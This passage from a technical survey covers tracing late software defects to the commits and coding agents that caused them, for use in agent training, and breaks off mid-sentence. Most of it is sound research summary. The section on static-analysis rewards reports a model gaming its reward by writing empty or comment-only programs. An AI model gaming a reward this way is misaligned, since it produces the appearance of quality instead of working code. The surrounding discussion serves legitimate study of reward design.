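Google's breakages were usually recent, the tests already existed, and the old versions still built. Late defects often lack all of these advantages. Labelling errors in a set of 91 older Java bugs indicate how much this matters. Another team had traced the bugs' origins by rerunning tests on past versions, and An and colleagues could use the history of 82. They discarded 14 because earlier work had shown the supposed origin to be wrong and one because the supposed origin had changed only licence comments, so at least 18% of the 82 labels were wrong.

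An old version may fail to build because a library it needs has disappeared or the compiler has changed. Git lets the user skip such a version, but skipping makes the answer less precise. If three versions in a row won't build and the next one fails the test, any of the four could be the culprit. Saving a runnable build when each change is made avoids this problem. The browser project Chromium has a script, *bisect-builds.py*, that downloads old builds and searches through them. In *Announcing Chrome for Testing per-commit builds for enhanced bisecting* (2025), one participant recalled a recent search that ended with two possible culprits, a case where a build for every change would have helped. A trainer who expects feedback months later could store a build alongside each trajectory.

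Even a stored build can fail when something outside it changes. In the ElasticSearch case, a test of the plugin download would now fail on every old version, including those that once worked, because GitHub changed its interface. The simplest precaution is to rerun the supposedly good version first. If it no longer passes, Google's checking program treats any identification of a culprit as unreliable, since the failure may depend on the date or the environment.

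Some defects surface late because they rarely cause a failure, as with the kernel's race conditions. *bayesian bisection* (2024) raises the difficulty that a passing test then proves little. If a broken version fails in only 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Google's update gives a broken version no chance of passing, so a single pass on one would set the true culprit's probability to zero, and no later failure could restore it. Using the actual chance of a pass, here 0.95, fixes this, but the search will need many more runs.

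The most basic difficulty is that no existing test caught the defect, so someone has to write one after the failure, and which change the search finds can depend on the test they choose. In the invented repository, the test from outside leads to B. A test that repeats the exact production request uses the feature added in C, so the search ends at C if older versions without that feature count as passing. A test that calls A's function directly with empty input fails on every version since day 0, which points to A, but whoever writes it has to assume that the function should handle empty input.

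## Finding the responsible change by working back from the fix

Once someone has fixed a defect, the fix shows which code had to change, and an investigator can use the repository's history to find where that code came from. Unlike bisection, this needs no failing test and no old version that still builds, so researchers have been able to try it on tens of thousands of past bugs.

### The SZZ algorithm

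The standard method is SZZ, named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, break it into three steps:

1. Find the fixes, by linking commits to entries in the project's list of bug reports.
2. For every line that a fix deleted or modified, ask version control which earlier commit last touched that line. Git's command for this is `git blame`.
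3. Discard commits that can't have caused the bug, such as those made after someone had already reported it.

SZZ returns the remaining commits, and there may be several. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) describes a Linux kernel bug of the kind SZZ handles well. Code that read firmware files assumed that block sizes were always multiples of four bytes. The fix removed the faulty expression, and the commit that had added this expression was the one that introduced the bug.

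Even SZZ's first step, identifying the commits that fix bugs, is unreliable. Lyu, Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Herbold and colleagues that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes did not fix bugs, because people had filed improvements and other requests as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

### Where line tracing fails

The second step works only if the fix deletes or modifies the lines that caused the bug. But 17.5% of the kernel fixes that Lyu, Kang and colleagues studied only add lines, which leaves no earlier lines to trace. That is why SZZ finds no responsible change in the invented repository.

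One workaround is to trace the lines around the added ones. If nobody has edited A's function since day 0, those lines lead to A. But if the developer had put the check in C, just before the call, the neighbouring lines would have led to C, although the failure was the same.

`git blame` finds the last commit to touch a line, but that commit may only have changed the line's indentation. Several variants of SZZ try to skip such commits. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments and formatting, MA-SZZ also ignores merges and similar bookkeeping, and RA-SZZ ignores *refactoring*, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Two other variants keep only one candidate commit: R-SZZ keeps the most recent, and L-SZZ keeps the one that changed the most lines. On the 200 kernel fixes that Risse and Böhme tested, none of these five variants beat the 2005 original.

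The cause may also be in a different file from the fix. Over 13% of the bug-introducing commits in the kernel data share no file with their fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant in a way that required a unit conversion in each of the several files that used it, but missed one file. The fix added the conversion there, but that file's history doesn't contain the commit that changed the constant.

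Searching further back helps only a little. Lyu, Kang and colleagues followed each line through its whole history instead of stopping at the last edit. They found the right commit for 3,115 of 17,552 bugs that SZZ had missed for reasons other than missing lines, but the search also returned every other commit in those lines' histories.

### How researchers know the right answer

To measure accuracy, researchers need bugs whose origin is already known. The largest collection comes from the "Fixes:" lines in Linux kernel commit messages. Lyu, Kang and colleagues extracted 76,046 pairs from them, each linking a fix to the commit that introduced the bug. Kernel developers wrote these lines, which went through the same review as the code.

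Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, built a smaller collection of 1,930 validated fixes from many GitHub projects. They searched automatically for commit messages in which a developer names the earlier commit that caused the bug, then checked the results by hand.

Both collections include only bugs whose origin a developer could name, which probably leaves out many of the hardest ones. Developers also sometimes name the wrong commit. *SZZBench* (2026) avoids both problems by constructing Git histories with known answers. These histories are useful for diagnosing why a tool fails, but they can't show how often it fails on real bugs.

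Three scores are standard. Let $B$ be the set of changes that introduced a bug and $\hat{B}$ the set that a method names. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|\hat{B}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the changes a method selects that caused a defect, and recall is the share of defect-causing changes that it selects. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If only change A caused the defect and a method selects A and C, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. When each defect has one responsible change and the method always selects exactly one, all three scores equal the share of defects for which it selects the right change.

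On the full kernel collection, the original SZZ and five variants all had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60.

### Letting an agent search

Until recently, the best results came from LLM4SZZ, a 2025 method in which a language model picks out suspicious statements and judges the commits that line tracing finds. Risse and Böhme had an agent do the search, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.5.

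The first version, SZZ-Agent, starts with ordinary SZZ. The agent reads the fix and each candidate commit, then either picks the earliest one that introduced the bug or rejects them all. If it rejects them all, or SZZ found none, the method collects the history of every file the fix touched and does a binary search. At each step, the agent reads the files as they stood at the halfway point and judges whether the bug was already there, without running any code. Once only a few dozen commits remain, it chooses among them directly.

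Risse and Böhme removed the "Fixes:" lines and the identifiers of the commits that introduced the bugs, and blocked internet access, so that an agent could not look up the answer. The table gives F1 scores for both their agents. The GitHub bugs come from Rosa and colleagues' collection, and another team had traced the Apache bugs by hand.

| Bugs | Fixes tested | SZZ | LLM4SZZ | SZZ-Agent | Simple-SZZ-Agent |
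|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 200 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Linux kernel, after training cutoff | 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GitHub, C and C++ | 100 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GitHub, Java | 75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Apache | 243 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The second row tests whether the model had memorised the answers. It covers 100 fixes that developers made between September 2025 and January 2026, after the model's training data ended in August 2025. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on them, so memory of the fixes doesn't explain its success. With samples this small, the difference between 0.77 and 0.81 could easily be chance. In training, the model may still have seen the older commits that introduced the bugs, but not the tags that identify them.

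The improvement doesn't come from using a stronger model either. When Risse and Böhme ran LLM4SZZ with Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 0.65 on the 200 kernel fixes, almost the same as with its usual model.

### Why the simpler agent works

Risse and Böhme then varied the point at which the agent stops the binary search and chooses directly. Skipping the binary search entirely worked best and cost least. They called this version Simple-SZZ-Agent. It gives the agent every commit that touched the fixed files and asks it to pick the one that introduced the bug. It did at least as well as SZZ-Agent on every set of bugs, at an average cost of $0.38 per fix instead of $0.67. With the open-source agent platform OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.86 on the recent kernel fixes for the same price. A much cheaper model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.79 at $0.04 per fix.

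Because there can be thousands of candidate commits, the agent searches them for a short piece of text from the fix or its message, typically about 21 characters. It then reads only the few commits that match.

This also works for fixes that only add lines. One kernel fix added three lines to check for a missing value, and its commit message included the function's name. The agent searched for that name and found the commit that had created the function, which was the change responsible for the defect. The fix on day 125 is very similar, so an agent could probably find A in the same way.

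SZZ-Agent works better with the commit message but can work without it. On the recent kernel fixes, it scored 0.73 with only the changed code, 0.77 with only the message and 0.81 with both.

### Searching freely, and repairing the answers

Simple-SZZ-Agent still can't find the commit that introduced a bug if that commit didn't change any of the fixed files. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by giving Claude Code the whole repository up to the fix and a short request to find the commit responsible. The researchers ran it three times on each of 79 Java bugs from Rosa and colleagues' collection, using Claude Sonnet 5.

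Earlier studies had hidden the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, but 32 of the 79 fix messages contained other clues. In one, the developer apologised for having caused the bug, which narrows the search to that person's commits. Kondo and colleagues also removed these clues.

Claude Code scored 0.771, while Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.696 on the same bugs with the same model and cost more. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code looked through the history, then opened commits that seemed relevant. It hardly used `git blame`.

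Claude Code disagreed with the official answer at least once on 22 of the 79 bugs. Two of the researchers examined these cases and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six, the official answer was wrong in seven, and the right answer was unclear in nine. They corrected four of the seven wrong official answers and removed the other three bugs, along with the nine unclear ones. On the remaining 67 bugs, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938.

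Correcting the labels this way could favour Claude Code, because the researchers fully examined only the cases where it disagreed with the label. Where it agreed, they checked that the named commit was plausible but did not look at alternatives, so they would have missed any mistake it shared with the label.

Most of the improvement came from removing twelve cases rather than correcting labels. Averaged over the three runs, Claude Code found 61.3 of 79 defect-causing commits (78%) before the removals and corrections, and 63 of 67 (94%) afterwards. Removing the twelve cases alone would have raised the figure to about 89%.

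The relabelling also raised the competing methods' scores. The four that use language models gained 0.12 or 0.13 in F1, compared with 0.17 for Claude Code. Some of Claude Code's extra gain is deserved, because it had named the corrected commit in 11 of 12 runs on the relabelled bugs. Its true accuracy on bugs like these probably lies between its scores before and after the relabelling.

For late defects, the removed cases matter more than the exact score. In four of the nine cases removed as unclear, an earlier commit contained a hidden fault and a later commit triggered it by using the code differently. The invented failure follows the same pattern, with A as the earlier commit and B or C as the later one. The score of 0.938 therefore applies to bugs with one clearly responsible commit, which late defects may often lack.

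### The cases that remain hard

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper agent on a much larger sample of 1,500 kernel fixes. The agent, AgentSZZ, uses the small model GPT-5-mini and five search tools, and its instructions recommend starting with `git blame`. It scored 0.748 overall and cost about one cent per fix.

The agent found 64% of the bug-introducing commits when the fix only added lines, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ. When the bug-introducing commit was outside the history of the fixed files, the agent found only 43%, compared with 16% for LLM4SZZ. Tracing a bug from one file to another is still difficult, even for an agent that can look anywhere.

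The scores of 0.748 for AgentSZZ and 0.81 for Simple-SZZ-Agent aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and samples. In a fairer comparison by Kondo and colleagues, which used Sonnet 5 on the 79 Java bugs, AgentSZZ scored 0.685, almost the same as Simple-SZZ-Agent. In three cases that Claude Code solved, AgentSZZ chose the commit that introduced the code that was later fixed, and never looked at the related change that had broken that code.

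Some fixes also contain many unrelated edits. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-SZZ*, describe a security fix with eight edits, only one of which concerned the flaw. Their method, which handles only security flaws, uses several agents to work out the cause, discard the irrelevant edits and trace the rest back until the flaw disappears. Its F1 was 0.74 on one set of C and C++ flaws, but 0.58 and 0.38 on two Java sets. These scores can't be compared with the others because the bugs are different and the agents also receive a public description of each flaw. On the first two sets, it beat the best older method by only 0.03 and 0.01.

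### From a named change to a reward label

When a method names the wrong change, the trainer penalises a harmless change and spares the defective one. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 60 of the 200 defects surfaced during the waiting period, and all 60 were assumed to be traced correctly. If the method instead names one change per defect and is right 80% of the time, the trainer penalises 48 defective changes and 12 harmless ones. The 12 defective changes it misses and the 140 whose defects nobody has found yet all count as clean, for a total of 152.

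Plain SZZ would be much worse, because it often flags several commits for one bug. For Kondo and colleagues' 79 bugs, it flagged 52 commits that had introduced the bugs and 134 that had not. If a trainer penalised every flagged commit, more than two-thirds of the penalties would be wrong.

The errors also tend to involve certain kinds of work. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) points out that a refactoring can overwrite a faulty line, and SZZ then identifies the refactoring as the cause of the bug. An agent that often tidies up old code would be penalised for bugs that others introduced, and might learn to leave old code alone.

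Asking the agent how sure it is won't help a trainer much in filtering out wrong answers. AgentSZZ had reported high confidence in 40 of the 50 errors that Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined. Repeating the search helps a little. Claude Code gave the same answer in all three runs for 68 of Kondo and colleagues' 79 bugs, and that answer matched the original label for 57 of the 68 (84%).

A separate review looks more promising. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* compared SZZ's answers with cases where a person, usually a maintainer of the project, had identified the responsible change. SZZ was wrong in 90 of 262 cases, or 34%. A panel of language models then reviewed the answers and rejected 77 of the 90 wrong ones, along with 18 of the 172 right ones. Of the remaining 167 answers, 13, or about 8%, were wrong. For a trainer, removing wrong answers is usually worth losing a few right ones.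 A rejected answer may leave the responsible change labelled clean, but a wrong answer does that and also penalises a change that didn't cause the defect.

None of these methods can start until there is a fix. In the invented repository, the fix comes on day 125, four days after the failure. If the team had told users not to send empty input instead of fixing the bug, there would have been no fix to trace, and A would have kept its clean label. The same is true of any defect that people notice but never fix. Risse and Böhme suggest that an agent might be able to start from a crash report, a failing test or a monitoring alert instead, but they have not tested this.

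## Dividing responsibility among several changes, people and agents

Bisection and tracing from the fix both identify a change, usually just one. But some failures occur only when two or three changes are combined, and others aren't caused by any change in the repository. A trainer who penalises one change per defect will assign blame incorrectly in both cases.

### Bugs that no change introduced

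Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues call a bug *intrinsic* if it comes from a change in the repository and *extrinsic* if its origin lies outside, for example in an external library, the operating system or a changed requirement. The ElasticSearch bug is extrinsic because the plugin download broke when GitHub changed its interface.

To tell the two apart, they ask why the perfect test began to fail. If the new code in the first failing change caused the failure, that change is also the bug-introducing change, and the bug is intrinsic. If the code was right and something outside it changed, the bug is extrinsic, and the first failing change is just the next commit after that. In the ElasticSearch case, that commit could have been a spelling correction in the documentation.

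The researchers used this method to sort 116 bugs from ElasticSearch and from Nova, part of the cloud platform OpenStack. Because nobody can run a perfect test, they read the code, bug reports and review discussions and inferred which snapshots would have failed it.

| | Nova | ElasticSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, introducing change found | 34 | 38 |
| Intrinsic, introducing change not found | 4 | 7 |
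| Extrinsic | 12 | 5 |
| Undecided | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 57 | 59 |

About 15% of the bugs were extrinsic. SZZ doesn't distinguish these from other bugs, so it can still attribute them to a change. If agents' code had the same share of extrinsic bugs, up to 15% of penalties would fall on code that was correct when the agent wrote it.

The boundary between the categories is not always clear. In one Nova bug, a condition added during development made a function need information that many existing calls did not supply. The researchers counted this as extrinsic because a requirement had changed, but arguably whoever added the condition should have updated the callers. The same dispute applies to change A. If the project only decided after day 0 that functions must handle empty input, A was correct and the bug is extrinsic.

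### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, many of Google Cloud's services failed around the world. One affected customer reprinted Google's incident report in full, in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The report describes a fault that had been in the code for two weeks:

- On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. The new code did not handle missing values. It went out region by region without trouble, because no existing policy made it run.
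- On 12 June, someone inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

Neither the code nor the blank policy would have caused the outage alone. The code had no *feature flag*, a switch for turning it on gradually, and Google believes one would have exposed the problem before it reached customers. In some larger regions, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all depended on, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's remedies cover the program's architecture, data replication, flags, testing and restarts.

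A trainer who looked only at the code history of Service Control would find the change of 29 May but miss the policy, which was stored in a database. A configuration change can have the same effect as the policy. Google Cloud (2026) blamed two hours of errors in its Gemini services that February on a configuration change that opened a code path that failed on certain requests.

### Three rules, three answers

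Dividing the blame for the hypothetical failure requires defining it first. If the failure is that production can crash on empty input, it requires A and at least one of B and C.

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, a change is to blame if the failure would not have happened without it. If the failure required change A and either B or C, it could not have happened without A, but it could still have happened without B or without C, because the other was enough alongside A. All the blame therefore falls on A.

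Another rule puts all the blame on the change that completed the conditions for the crash. A was harmless alone, and B first made a crash possible on day 40, so the rule blames B. The rerun test from outside found B for the same reason. If the developers had merged C before B, the rule would have blamed C, although all three changes would have been the same.

The *Shapley value* removes this dependence on the order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Applied to changes, it means adding them in every possible order, charging the one that makes the crash possible each time, and taking the average:

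$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of changes, $P_i$ is the set of changes that come before change $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is 1 if the program can crash with that set and 0 if it can't. Three changes have six orders:

| Order | Change that makes the crash possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
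| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the conditions in four of the six orders and gets 2/3 of the blame. B and C each do so in one order and each get 1/6.

All three answers change if "the failure" means only the particular crash on day 121, which came through C and did not involve B. Under the but-for test, A and C are then each fully responsible. The completing change is C, and the Shapley value gives A and C half the responsibility each. The broader definition seems better for training, because luck largely determines which caller receives empty input first.

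The but-for test fails when two changes each contain a fault that could crash the program alone. Removing either change leaves the crash in place, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Under the Shapley value, each gets half the blame. In the Google outage, the crash needed both the code and the policy, so both are fully to blame under the but-for test, and the Shapley value is again half for each. Blaming the completing change works badly in that case, because whoever left the fields blank would take all the blame for a crash that ordinary error handling should have prevented.

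### The cost of testing every combination

Computing the exact Shapley value requires knowing whether the program fails with each possible combination of changes. Three changes have 8 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576. A trainer can instead sample random orders for adding the changes and find the change in each order that first makes the program fail. As long as adding a change never repairs the failure, a binary search finds it in at most 5 runs for 20 changes. So 100 orders need at most 500 runs and estimate a share of 1/6 with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At three hours per run, which would not be unusual for a database like SAP's, 500 runs take about two months of machine time for one defect, so it makes sense to shorten the list of candidate changes first.

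Many of the combinations also aren't working programs. B and C call a function that A created, so without A they may not build. If later changes have edited A's lines, someone has to resolve version control conflicts by hand to remove A.

If a program that doesn't build counts as one that doesn't fail, A is blamed for everything built on top of it. Suppose A had been flawless and C had contained a mistake of its own, just after the call to A's function. C fails with A and doesn't build without it, so the Shapley value would give A half the blame for C's mistake, and the but-for test would give A all of it.

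Replacing a change with a corrected version works better than removing it. The fix from day 125 shows what a corrected A looks like, and corrected versions of B and C would filter out empty input before the call. All eight combinations should then build, and the shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This comparison is also closer to what a trainer wants to know, because training can't undo the decision to write the function but can change how the agent writes the next one.

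### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

Researchers who train several agents on one shared reward have the same difficulty, since the reward does not show which agent earned it. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed an answer around 2000, now called the *difference reward*:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

$G$ is the shared reward and $z$ is what all the agents did. In the second term, a fixed default action $c_i$ replaces what agent $i$ did, while everyone else's actions stay the same. Let $G$ be −1 if the program can crash and 0 otherwise, and let each default action be the corrected version of that agent's change. The formula then expresses the but-for test in numbers, so A gets −1 − 0 = −1, while B and C each get −1 − (−1) = 0.

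The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so the agent can increase its own reward only by increasing the shared one. Subtracting it also removes some of the variation caused by other agents. The rewards need not add up to the total. In the Google outage, the code and the policy would each get −1, although there was only one outage. Counting the outage twice does no harm if the aim is to improve two separate decisions, though it would be a mistake if one were dividing a bill.

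COMA, a method that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), compares the action with what the agent would have done on average instead of with a fixed default:

$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (u_{-i}, u'_i))$$

$Q$ is the expected return when the agents take the joint action $u$ in state $s$, and a separate network called the *critic* learns to estimate it. The sum covers every action $u'_i$ that agent $i$ could have taken, weighting each by its probability under the policy $\pi_i$ after history $h_i$, while the other agents' actions $u_{-i}$ stay fixed. Suppose the policy behind A leaves out such a check 30% of the time. The average outcome is then −0.3, so leaving the check out receives −1 − (−0.3) = −0.7, and including it receives +0.3.

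A repository lacks several things that these methods need:

- COMA's agents act at the same moment, so it is reasonable to change one action and hold the others fixed. B came 40 days after A, and its author may have read A's function first. If the function had rejected empty input with an error, that author might have written B differently.
- The critic learns from many repeated episodes. In COMA's experiments these were battles in the video game StarCraft. A repository's history happens only once.
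- A StarCraft unit has a short list of possible moves, whereas the number of possible edits has no practical limit. Human authors also have no known probabilities to average over.

A trainer can sometimes use stored attempts to estimate A's advantage without a critic. Suppose A came from a group of ten attempts at the same task, as in the training that Golubev and colleagues describe. The trainer could replace A with each of the other nine in turn, keep B and C on top, and run the failing test. If three of the ten versions crash, the baseline is −0.3 and A's advantage is −0.7. This works only if the other attempts provide a function that B and C can call in the same way.

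### A fair share and a useful penalty

Dividing responsibility for legal or moral reasons means deciding who should have known better or who should pay. A training penalty is meant to make the policy write better code next time, so it may need to fall on an entirely different party from the one held responsible. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. If A were a kernel patch, the submitter would be responsible for the missing check. But if the trainer therefore didn't penalize the agent, the agent would be just as likely to omit the next check.

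A similar problem arises with the reviewer who approved A. The failure would not have happened if the reviewer had asked for the check, so it seems fair to give the reviewer a share. The Shapley value then gives A and the reviewer 5/12 each, and B and C 1/12 each. A's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12 because somebody else missed the same mistake. An agent trained on these shares would be penalised less in repositories where more reviewers missed its mistakes. A's difference reward remains −1 however many people reviewed it. If the reviewer is also a model, the trainer can penalise its trajectory separately.

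Whether A was a mistake depends on what the person who wrote the instructions asked for. If the person stated that callers would filter out empty input, A followed the instructions, and penalising it would teach the agent to distrust its instructions or to add unnecessary checks everywhere. If the person asked for empty input to be handled, the omission was an error. Most instructions probably don't cover empty input, and then the answer depends on what the agent could have learned from neighbouring functions or by asking.

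A useful test is whether a better agent, with only the information available on day 0, would have acted differently. By this test, the ElasticSearch plugin code deserves no penalty. An agent that had written Google's code of 29 May should be penalized, even though someone else entered the blank policy, because checking for missing values is ordinary practice.

For these reasons the difference reward, with a corrected version as the default, looks like the better starting point for training. Its main weakness is that it assigns no penalty to B or C. The second agent might benefit from learning to check how a function handles empty input before calling it, and the Shapley value's 1/6 would at least encourage that. A trainer could add a similar small penalty for callers, and use Shapley shares where the difference reward assigns no penalty to anyone. It makes sense to keep the penalties separate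 even if the same model wrote both A and C, because leaving out a check and calling a function without reading it are different mistakes.

### Finding out who wrote a change

To apply any of these penalties to the right policy, the trainer must identify which policy wrote the change. Git records one author per commit, often the person running the agent. Some agents add a *trailer*, a line at the end of the commit message that names them as co-author, but the person can delete it.

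Counting agents' commits shows how incomplete these records are. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, which is still a minimum. Claude Code mostly leaves trailers in commit messages and does not use its own account, so relying on a single method can undercount its commits by a factor of about 30.

Some agents' work is also mislabelled as human. AIDev is a large collection of *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge a change. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of those labelled human contain text disclosing that an agent helped.

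Without a disclosure, one can try to recognise an agent by its habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, and it identified the right agent with an F1 of 97.2%. Every pull request came from one of the five, which made the task easier than a trainer's. AgenTag's method for detecting undisclosed agent work reached 0.85 using only the text of the pull request, and adding the code barely helped. Suppose such a detector catches 85% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 15% of people's. If agents wrote 200 out of 1,000 pull requests, it would flag 170 by agents and 120 by people, so about 41% of those flagged would be human work. Identifying the agent would also not show which version of the model wrote the change.

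The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag named the agent and the model version until Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) reduced it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in July. Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Jeff Layton, quoted by Laurent Pinchart (2026), wanted to drop the requirement altogether because not everyone followed it, and called the data "flawed at best". Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag so that reviewers would know to evaluate such patches differently, and mentioned companies that refuse to reveal which model they use. The shorter tag is probably enough for a reviewer, but a trainer can no longer use it to identify the policy that assisted with a patch.

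Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested also recording what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests. That would help, since a model that only wrote A's tests should not be penalised for A's code as if it had written the function.

The most detailed proposal is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a format for recording who wrote each range of lines. A record can mark the range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation that produced it. With such a record for A, a trainer could trace the function back to the agent's conversation about it. But finding the record months later depends on `git blame`, so a change that only reindents the function would hide A, as it does in SZZ. Storing a hash of the lines, a short code computed from their content, helps locate the record if someone moves them unchanged.

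Agent Trace was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0. The specification includes no error rates and does not settle how to handle merges or rebases. A rebase rewrites a series of commits and gives them new identifiers. Several companies back Agent Trace, including Cognition (2026), the maker of the coding agent Devin. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated it "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams.

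Public data that link agents' sessions to commits are scarce. According to *Between the Commits* (2026), the closest dataset covers 205 repositories with a median of 8 recorded sessions each, and 57.1% of them contain no AI-authored commits. A company that trains its own agent can record the link itself by saving the policy version and the commit's identifier with every trajectory. It should also save a hash of the added lines, because the identifier may no longer exist by day 125.

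## Using earlier signals in place of the late defect

Even when attribution works perfectly, the trainer learns about change A only on day 125. The trainer could instead reward the agent based on a *proxy signal*, something measurable much sooner that tends to go with sound code. The table lists the main candidates in order of arrival, with the result each would probably have given for A.

| Arrives | Signal | What it is known to track | Likely result for A |
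|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Static analysis, which inspects code without running it | Faults that match its rules | No fault found |
| At once | A learned score for the trajectory | Whether the tests pass | Good |
| At once | A learned risk score for the commit | Whether someone later traces a bug to it | Uncertain |
| Within an hour | The user's reaction | Whether the user is satisfied | Satisfied |
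| Within days | Whether the edit stays in the code | Whether people want to keep it | Kept |
| Within a month | Whether the change needs a follow-up fix | Defects that surface quickly | No fix |

Of the earlier signals, a follow-up fix is the closest to a late defect, because it is evidence of a real defect that happened to surface early. How many defects it reveals depends on how quickly a project's defects tend to surface, which varied widely among the projects Cabral and colleagues studied.

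A trainer could multiply the number of quick fixes by a constant to estimate the number of late ones. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, calls this kind of estimate an "autosurrogate". The estimate is wrong if agents' defects surface at different speeds, as in the earlier example of two equally careful agents.

### Static analysis as a reward

A static analyser can check code seconds after an agent writes it. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a system that uses this check as part of a reward. The reward is a weighted average of the share of unit tests a program passes and an analyser score, which is 1 if the analyser finds no problem and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1. On security tasks, the analyser looks for paths by which unchecked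 user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command. On other tasks, the analyser is MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type information in Python code.

They also trained models on each half of the reward alone. These are the results for their largest model on 85 database tasks:

| Reward used in training | Passes the tests | Passes the analyser | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
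| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

On one set of tasks, training on tests alone produced code that usually worked but almost always had a security flaw. This is worrying because most coding agents train on tests. The effect was much smaller on the other two sets, where the share of programs passing the analyser fell by 4 points on one and 1 point on the other.

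The analyser is no safer as the only reward. In an early experiment, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, and so had no flaws.

The same analyser supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so a score of 100% means only that the model learned to satisfy the analyser. The programs were also short and self-contained, whereas many late defects involve code in several places. MyPy would not have flagged A, since an empty list can have the same type as a non-empty one. A stricter rule could require a check for empty input everywhere, but it would also flag every function whose callers already filter out empty input.

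*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a graded score from another analyser, Pylint, on the grounds that the properties it checks often correlate with correctness and robustness. A graded score gives the model more to learn from than pass or fail, but a fault that matches none of Pylint's rules still doesn't lower the score.

### Learned scores for trajectories

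A *reward model* learns from examples to score an agent's work. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trains one to read a coding agent's whole trajectory and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the agent solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and computing it doesn't require running the code.

An agent trained on this score plus a reward based on the tests (1 for solving the task, 0 for failing and −0.5 for not finishing) solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. An agent trained on test results alone solved 51.8%.

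A reward model can distinguish between attempts that all pass the tests, which a reward based only on tests cannot. But Shum and colleagues used test results to label the trajectories their model learned from, so it was not trained to score an attempt lower for missing a check that no test covered. With enough defects traced to the changes that caused them, a trainer could use those as labels instead.

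A reward model can also do well in one use and fail badly in another. Two early versions improved results by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when used to pick the best of several attempts. But training went smoothly with the first and collapsed with the second, which often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones. The second was also poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its scores differed from actual success rates, by 0.21 on average compared with 0.08 for the first. A trainer can check calibration against test results immediately, but can check a score for late defects only after the defects surface.

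### Risk scores for commits

Qu's article on kernel bugs also presents VulnBERT, a model that estimates the risk that a commit introduces a bug. It combines 51 hand-written features, such as whether the commit takes a lock without releasing it, with a language model that processes the edit. Qu trained it on commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. It flagged 92.2% of the bug-introducing commits and 1.2% of the safe ones. Of the commits it flagged, 98.7% had introduced bugs.

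These figures would be remarkable if they held in practice, but there are several reasons for doubt:

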